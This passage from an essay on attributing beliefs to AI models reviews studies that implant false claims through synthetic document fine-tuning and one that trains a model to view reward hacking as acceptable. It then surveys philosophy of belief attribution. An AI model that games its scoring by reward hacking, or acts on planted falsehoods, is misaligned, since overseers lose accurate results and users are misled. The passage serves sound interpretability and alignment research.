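Another workaround is to train a model to believe something false, so that researchers know in advance what it believes. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried this with 24 false claims, including one that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. For most of their experiments, they trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that treated one of the claims as true. They compared this method, called *synthetic document fine-tuning*, with prompts that argued for the claim and with direct edits to the network's weights.

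To count a claim as a belief, Slocum and colleagues required the model to do more than repeat it. They tested whether the model would use the claim in related tasks, such as writing software for a smart oven. Some questions were several steps removed from the claim, such as how much bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, which depends on how quickly hot ovens wear out. They also challenged the model directly. In one test, they told it that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. In another, a second model argued against the claim for four turns. Finally, they used probes to compare the model's internal representation of the claim with its representation of true statements.

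The persuasive prompts did well on related tasks, but the models often abandoned the claim when challenged. Direct editing performed poorly throughout. With the synthetic documents, the models often applied the claim to related tasks, kept it when challenged, and represented it internally in a way that resembled genuine knowledge. The documents worked less well for claims that contradicted basic facts. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but recognised it as false when asked to find errors in a text.

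Teaching a model a false claim provides partial ground truth, because the researchers choose the claim and can check how the model answered before the training. They also ask about the claim without assigning the model a character or giving it an obvious motive to lie. If the trained model sets a smart oven to 450°F, role play and deception are less likely explanations than they would be for a reply it gave while playing a secret agent. But the researchers know only what they taught the model, not what it came to believe. Smith and colleagues point out that checking whether the training worked requires the same kinds of evidence as identifying any other belief.

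Training a model on documents meant to implant a belief also teaches it what to talk about. If we treat the documents as an instrument for the belief, this can violate the exclusion restriction, which requires that they affect the model's behavior only through that belief. Slocum and colleagues found that their models brought up the implanted claim in reply to unrelated questions unless the researchers mixed ordinary web text into the training data and took care over how they marked the synthetic documents. A model that keeps mentioning hot ovens may therefore have acquired a habit as well as a belief.

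In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) added a test that earlier experiments had not covered. Models that learn *reward hacking*, which means earning reward by exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, can start misbehaving in unrelated situations. Telling a model during training that this cheating is acceptable can prevent this wider misbehaviour, so they tested whether an implanted belief that it is acceptable would do the same. They trained a model on about 56,000 documents presenting reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then described reward hacking favourably, applied the idea to related questions, defended it in debate and approved of its own examples of cheating.

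They then trained the model on programming problems that it could pass only by cheating. If it had fully absorbed the idea that cheating was acceptable, learning to cheat should not have made it misbehave more generally. Instead, its scores on a combined measure of misconduct ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had learned to cheat without reading the documents. Instructions that called cheating acceptable did prevent this broader misconduct. The model trained on the documents had given the right answers on every test of belief, but it did not respond to further training as expected.

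The model may have learned to express the belief without absorbing it. Or it may have absorbed the belief too weakly to override an older association between cheating and misconduct, which the documents may have strengthened. Jose and Stastny favour an explanation based on associations. In a separate experiment, documents that linked reward hacking to particular ethical views did affect what the model learned later, apparently because they created a new association instead of opposing an old one. The implanted claim was partly a value judgement, that a certain kind of cheating is acceptable, so the result may not apply to a factual belief about the temperature of an oven.

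## If no possible evidence separates two attributions of belief, is one of them right?

Researchers may test a model in every way they can think of and still disagree about what it believes. They may have missed the right test, or there may be nothing more to find out. They can't tell which from observational equivalence alone, because equivalence depends on what the observer records.

Sometimes two attributions of belief fit all the evidence we have, but more evidence could separate them. A year of hospital records could not show what an AI expected a second drug to do, but introducing the drug would. In other cases, no behaviour could separate them. Even if we knew what a person would do in every situation, we couldn't tell whether they were rational or anti-rational with the opposite goals, though facts about their brain might tell us. The most extreme possibility is that two attributions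 fit every physical fact about the agent, its surroundings and its history.

Proofs of non-identifiability usually concern the first two situations. They show that an observer can't find the answer in certain records, but not whether an answer exists. For example, a tree that burned down in 1850 had either an odd or an even number of leaves, although nobody counted them and no evidence today could show which.

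To conclude that there is no fact about what an agent believes, we need two further premises. The first is that physical facts determine any facts there are about belief. The second is that both attributions fit the physical facts equally well under every correct principle connecting physical facts to beliefs. We need such principles because a list of particles and forces doesn't mention beliefs, so on its own it is consistent with every attribution. Philosophers disagree about what the principles are.

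Two attributions can also both be right because they mean the same thing, just as 20 degrees Celsius and 68 degrees Fahrenheit are the same temperature.

### Quine's rabbits

In *Word and Object* (1960), the philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist trying to translate an unknown language. Its speakers assent to the word "gavagai" whenever they see a rabbit. The word could mean "rabbit", but anyone who sees a rabbit also sees parts of one, so it could mean "attached rabbit part" instead. The linguist might point to a rabbit's ear and then its foot, and ask whether they are the same gavagai. A yes rules out rabbit parts if the linguist translates the speakers' word in that question as "same", but not if the linguist translates it as "part of the same animal as". By adjusting the translations of other words in this way, the linguist can keep both translations of "gavagai" consistent with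 everything the speakers say.

Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is right. This also threatens the idea that there are facts about what people believe, since we often work out what someone believes by translating their words. Quine accepted that we can't do without talk of beliefs in daily life. But the philosopher Daniel Dennett recalls in *Review of Fodor, Psychosemantics* (1988) that Quine called such talk an "essentially dramatic idiom" and did not think it could straightforwardly be made into real science.

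Noam Chomsky objected that Quine had found only the ordinary gap between evidence and theory. Physicists' evidence also fits more than one theory, but we don't conclude that there are no facts about electrons. Quine replied that translation would remain open even if we knew all the physical facts. This is the right kind of reply because it concerns which facts exist, not just what the linguist can observe. But it depends on his view that only dispositions to speak and respond could make a translation right. Someone could accept everything Quine says about the linguist's evidence and still reject his conclusion if they think the way a brain represents rabbits also helps determine which translation is right.

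### Charity and rationality

Donald Davidson thought that interpreters could make progress by assuming that the people they interpret are mostly right, an assumption known as the *principle of charity*. Suppose a stranger says "plim" whenever it rains. The word might mean "it is raining", in which case the stranger has a true belief, or "it is dry", in which case the stranger has a false one. Charity favours the first interpretation. Davidson argued in *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974) that an interpreter must work out meanings and beliefs together, much as decision theorists work out beliefs and desires together. If more than one interpretation still fits the evidence, Davidson compared the choice between them to the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit.

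In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) treated this as a question about what makes attributions of belief correct. He imagined that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including his history and what would happen to him in other circumstances, but nothing yet about his beliefs, desires or language, and asked how far the physical facts determine the others. He assumed that two physically identical Karls must have the same beliefs, and that where the physical facts don't determine a belief, the belief is indeterminate. This is the first premise we needed above.

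Lewis then proposed six constraints on how to interpret Karl. One, *charity*, requires us to attribute the beliefs and desires that Karl ought to have, given his life. Another, *rationalisation*, requires those beliefs and desires to give him good reasons for what he does, ideally by making his actions maximise expected utility. This rules out the anti-rational planner. The other four concern his language and its relation to his beliefs.

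Lewis's version of charity asks what we would believe if we had Karl's evidence, which avoids the common objection that charity makes everyone agree with the interpreter. It may support attributing a false belief about oven temperatures to a model trained on documents that assert it. But this version doesn't always give a clear answer. The woman who was indifferent about insurance might give her husband a 0.90 chance of recovery and value money equally in both outcomes, or give him a 0.10 chance and value a dollar 81 times as much if he recovers. If her doctors told her that one patient in ten recovers, charity about beliefs favours 0.10, but charity about desires might favour 0.90, because a ratio of 81 seems hard to understand.

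Lewis doubted that two perfect but substantially different interpretations could exist. He thought that finding such a pair would show that we had missed a constraint. That is a reasonable hope for people, but not a proof. His constraints come from common sense about persons, and he considered it an empirical claim that almost every human fits them. We have much less reason to assume that every AI fits them. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis also wrote that he had stated the problem too individualistically, because facts about others of the same kind as the person being interpreted matter too. For a language model, it is unclear whether that kind would include only copies of the same network or all language models.

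### Beliefs as patterns

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) compares beliefs to centres of gravity. A centre of gravity helps us predict how an object will move, though it is not a part that someone could cut out. Similarly, we predict an agent's actions by treating it as rational and attributing beliefs and desires to it, which Dennett calls taking the *intentional stance*.

Dennett uses data compression to explain when a pattern is real. Sending a picture of 900 black or white dots one by one takes 900 bits. If the picture consists of regular black and white bars with nine dots wrong, we can instead send a short rule for the bars and the positions of the nine errors, at about 10 bits each. Dennett counts the bars as a real pattern because this shorter description exists, even if nobody notices them. If half the dots were wrong, listing the errors would remove any saving.

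What a model believes may also be indeterminate when two attributions make different predictions and each fits the model's behavior imperfectly. Suppose one observer attributes to a coding agent the belief that nobody checks its work, and another attributes the belief that its users permit shortcuts. Each correctly predicts the agent's conduct in 900 of 1,000 tasks, but they make mistakes on different tasks, so the two attributions are not observationally equivalent. Dennett held that in such cases there may be no deeper fact about which beliefs the agent really has. Both attributions are useful approximations, and a third account that predicted 980 tasks correctly would give us a reason to abandon them.

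The main objection to Dennett's account is that it attributes beliefs too easily. In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds sensible conversations by looking up every reply in a vast table. The machine's replies would contain the same patterns as an intelligent person's, but few people think it would understand anything. Dennett's defenders can answer that no such table could fit in the universe, so anything that behaved this way would need a more sophisticated mechanism. This is a good reply if we want to know which real systems have beliefs, but it doesn't answer Block's conceptual point that two systems with the same behaviour might differ in whether they have beliefs.

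### Beliefs as inner states

Realists about belief say this difference lies inside the system. According to Jerry Fodor, to believe something is to have a sentence-like structure in the brain that plays a certain role in reasoning. Block's machine lacks such structures, so it has no beliefs. Fodor and Ernest Lepore examine the opposing view in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?* They quote Dennett's 1987 sketch of an emerging consensus that beliefs do not strictly exist, although we can't do without talking about them. By 1991 Dennett was defending a "mild" realism, on which beliefs are about as real as centres of gravity.

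Realists need to explain what gives an inner state its content. Looking inside a network doesn't settle this, since researchers can often find many different circuits that explain the same behaviour. The view that a state represents whatever usually causes it can also leave the content ambiguous. Suppose the AI in the vault has a state that becomes active both when there is a diamond on the stand and when someone covers the lens with a perfect picture of one. The state might represent "diamond" or "diamond or picture of a diamond". If it represents the latter, the AI made no mistake when it saw the picture.

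Fodor proposed an answer to this problem in *Psychosemantics* (1987). On his account, the state represents diamonds, since the picture activates it only because diamonds do. If diamonds stopped activating it, pictures would too, but diamonds could activate it even if pictures did not. This may work for a person who has handled diamonds. For an AI that has only received camera footage, the dependence could be reversed, since a diamond affects the AI only by producing a certain kind of image. Fodor's test might then imply that the state represents the image. The realist can still say that there is a fact about what the state represents, but finding it would require knowing how the state depends on its causes, as well as what the AI does.

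### Zynda's other belief function

Many decision theorists have hoped to avoid these disputes by defining degrees of belief in terms of preferences. They rely on *representation theorems*, such as Savage's, which derive a unique probability function from preferences that satisfy certain axioms. Rescaling belief and utility removes this uniqueness unless utilities are the same in every state. Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, found another problem, which remains even if we know the utilities.

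Take an agent with probability function p, and define a new belief function b = 9p + 1. It runs from 1 for an impossible event to 10 for a certain one. Now replace expected utility with the rule

V(f) = Σ (b(s) − 1) u(f(s)) = 9 Σ p(s) u(f(s))

V is always nine times the expected utility, so it ranks every option in the same order. Suppose the agent values money at face value and can choose between a ticket that pays $10 if it rains and a certain $3.20:

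| | Probability and expected utility | Zynda's function and rule |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in rain | 0.3 | 3.7 |
| Belief in no rain | 0.7 | 7.3 |
| Belief in rain or no rain | 1 | 10 |
| Value of the ticket | 3.0 | 27.0 |
| Value of the certain $3.20 | 3.2 | 28.8 |

Either way, the agent takes the certain money. But b breaks the laws of probability, since 3.7 and 7.3 add up to 11 instead of 10. The agent's choices therefore can't show that its degrees of belief are probabilities unless we assume that it maximises expected utility.

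*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* discusses when two representations are just different ways of saying the same thing, and what a realist about degrees of belief must say about such cases. It seems plausible that p and b describe the same state in different units, because they always rank events in the same order of likelihood. Rescaled beliefs can rank events differently, so we can't dismiss the difference between them as a difference of units.

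Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, show what we lose if we extend this reply to every belief function that fits the choices. Another such function is 1/(1 − p) − 2, with certainty set to infinity. It turns probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99 into 0, 8 and 98. The step from 0.5 to 0.9 is much bigger than the step from 0.9 to 0.99 in probability, but much smaller on the new scale. If only the features shared by all these functions are real, as Zynda suggests, we can say that an agent thinks rain is more likely than snow, but not that it thinks rain is *much* more likely. We also can't say that one person is more confident of rain than another.

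Meacham and Weisberg think this loses too much. People decide instantly whether to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 or on George W. Bush being an alien, but take longer to decide whether Bush or Dick Cheney is more likely to be one. The size of the gap in confidence seems to explain the difference in time. This is good evidence that degrees of belief involve more than an ordering, but it doesn't show that they are probabilities, because we could restate any law linking p to thinking time in terms of b.

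### What representation theorems leave out

Meacham and Weisberg have a more general objection. An agent whose choices look like those of an expected utility maximiser may not be one, just as a cash machine that behaves in some ways like a bank clerk isn't one. They imagine that a blow to the head gives Sherlock Holmes all of Moriarty's beliefs and desires but leaves his preferences unchanged. Holmes now wants to endanger Irene Adler and is confident that a certain plan would do it, yet he still prefers to keep her safe. Because his preferences are the same, a representation theorem would assign him his old beliefs. Easwaran (2014) similarly argues in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems* that these theorems give no reason to think the constructed probabilities match the agent's degrees of belief.

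One objection is that Holmes's condition is impossible because preferences must follow from beliefs and desires. Meacham and Weisberg reply that if this is an empirical claim, the evidence is against it. Many people will drive across town to save $10 on a $50 grocery bill but not to save $10 on a $2,295 computer, and in experiments people reliably violate the axioms. A defender could claim only that the theorem is approximately right, but rival theories predict human choices better. Or they could claim that it would be right for anyone who satisfied the axioms, but we have no evidence about what such people would be like.

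If the claim is instead true by definition, it loses most of its interest. Ordinary people violate the axioms, so they would have no degrees of belief in the new sense. Anyone who did have them would maximise expected utility automatically, so advising them to do so would be pointless. An AI might satisfy the axioms better than people do, which would weaken the objection based on shopping. But Holmes satisfies them perfectly, so even if the AI did too, that would not show that its beliefs were the ones in the representation.

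In *What Are Degrees of Belief?* (2007), Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek imagine a Zen monk who has degrees of belief but doesn't prefer anything to anything else, so we can't construct his beliefs from his preferences. They conclude that we should treat degree of belief as a basic concept instead of defining it through preference. A defender of the theorems could ask what the monk would choose if he came to care about something. To infer his current beliefs from his answer, we would have to assume that acquiring preferences would leave his beliefs unchanged, which is another exclusion restriction.

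People usually defend the standard representation as the simplest or most useful. The rule for b requires us to subtract 1 before every calculation, and b doesn't fit neatly into the usual formula for updating on evidence. If p and b are the same state in different units, these are good reasons to use p, and the choice is only a matter of convenience. But in Holmes's case, the simplest explanation of his choices, that he wants Adler to be safe, is false. Simplicity can guide our choice of units, but we need some reason to think that minds are simple before we treat simplicity as evidence about what someone believes.

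### Four criteria for language models

Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein argue in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that methods based on choices are poorly suited to language models, because we can't really pay a model and don't know whether it would care about money. They wrote in 2024 that models' behaviour was too limited to support such methods. Models now carry out long tasks as agents, so observers have much more conduct to interpret, but the problem with payment remains. Herrmann and Levinstein propose looking for an internal representation that meets four criteria, each of which it can satisfy to a greater or lesser degree:

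- *accuracy*: it is mostly right on questions where we expect the model to have true beliefs;
- *coherence*: it roughly obeys logic and probability, and doesn't change when we reword a sentence;
- *uniformity*: we can read it in the same way for different subjects;
- *use*: the model relies on it, as it would rely on a belief, to decide what to output.

If beliefs are states that guide action, a model's use of a representation comes closest to defining belief. Accepting that definition doesn't settle whether the model uses a particular representation, so experimenters have to test it. For example, they can flip the representation of "umbrellas keep people dry" from true to false and see whether the model stops recommending an umbrella in the rain.

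Accuracy is different, because a false belief is still a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein include it partly because true beliefs would help explain why models perform so well, and they connect it with Davidson's principle of charity. They considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead, which would be closer to Lewis's version of charity, but reasonableness is harder to test. They accept that reasonableness might be the better criterion for models trained on unusual data. So accuracy is best understood as evidence that we have found the right representation. We check it on easy questions, hoping to learn what the model believes about hard ones.

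Coherence is partly evidence of belief and partly built into its definition. Davidson and Lewis both thought that an agent must be fairly coherent to have beliefs, but nothing in the network determines how much incoherence to allow. Coherence is especially useful as a test where nobody knows the answer. The number of stars in the Milky Way is either even or odd, so the probabilities of the two should add to 1. A representation of "true and easy to verify" would give both claims a value near zero, so this test could rule it out, although Herrmann and Levinstein list that property among those that coherence alone does not rule out.

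Uniformity is the requirement that depends most on our own purposes. Suppose a network represents truth in one way for cities and another way for numbers. A simple probe could not read both. If someone later invented a method for predicting where to look for each subject, the same network might count as highly uniform. Its internal states would not have changed, so we can hardly say that improving our tools gave it beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein describe uniformity as a pragmatic requirement and accept that a network without it might still have beliefs in some sense.

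Adding criteria can shrink the equivalence class in two ways. Experimenters can change one candidate representation, see that the model's output stays the same, and so discover that the model doesn't use it. They can also reject a candidate because it is harder to read than another, which is a choice about which representations to call beliefs. That choice can be sensible, but it gives no reason to think the rejected candidate is less real.

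Even together, the four criteria don't rule out every alternative. For example, the model might represent "what careful experts would conclude" rather than what is true. A trick that fooled the experts but not the network could still distinguish the two, so the question is undecided only on the current evidence. This alternative therefore gives us no reason to doubt that there is a fact about which representation the model has.

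### Models without a single belief

Some critics think that language models have no beliefs because all they do is predict the next word. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's goal with how it achieves the goal. Evolution selected humans for their ability to reproduce, yet humans track the truth about many things because doing so helps them reproduce. A model could likewise track the truth because doing so improves its predictions.

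They nevertheless accept that current models may have no representation that meets their criteria, in which case they think it would probably not be very useful to describe the models as having beliefs. Some weak evidence for a middle position comes from Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, who found in 2023 that the direction representing truth in a network seemed to differ between positive and negative statements about cities. One explanation they considered is that models represent the truth of various kinds of statement without a single feature for truth.

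A model might also use different states for different tasks. Suppose one state leads it to say, when asked, that a developer is real with probability 0.8, while another leads it to act as though the probability were 0.1. This would be one explanation of the conflict between words and actions that makes deception tests ambiguous. An observer who knew every detail of the network could describe both states and still be unable to say which number was the model's belief. There would be no single true value to find, as there is in an ordinary identified set, so reporting a range from 0.1 to 0.8 would wrongly suggest that the model had one degree of belief within that range.
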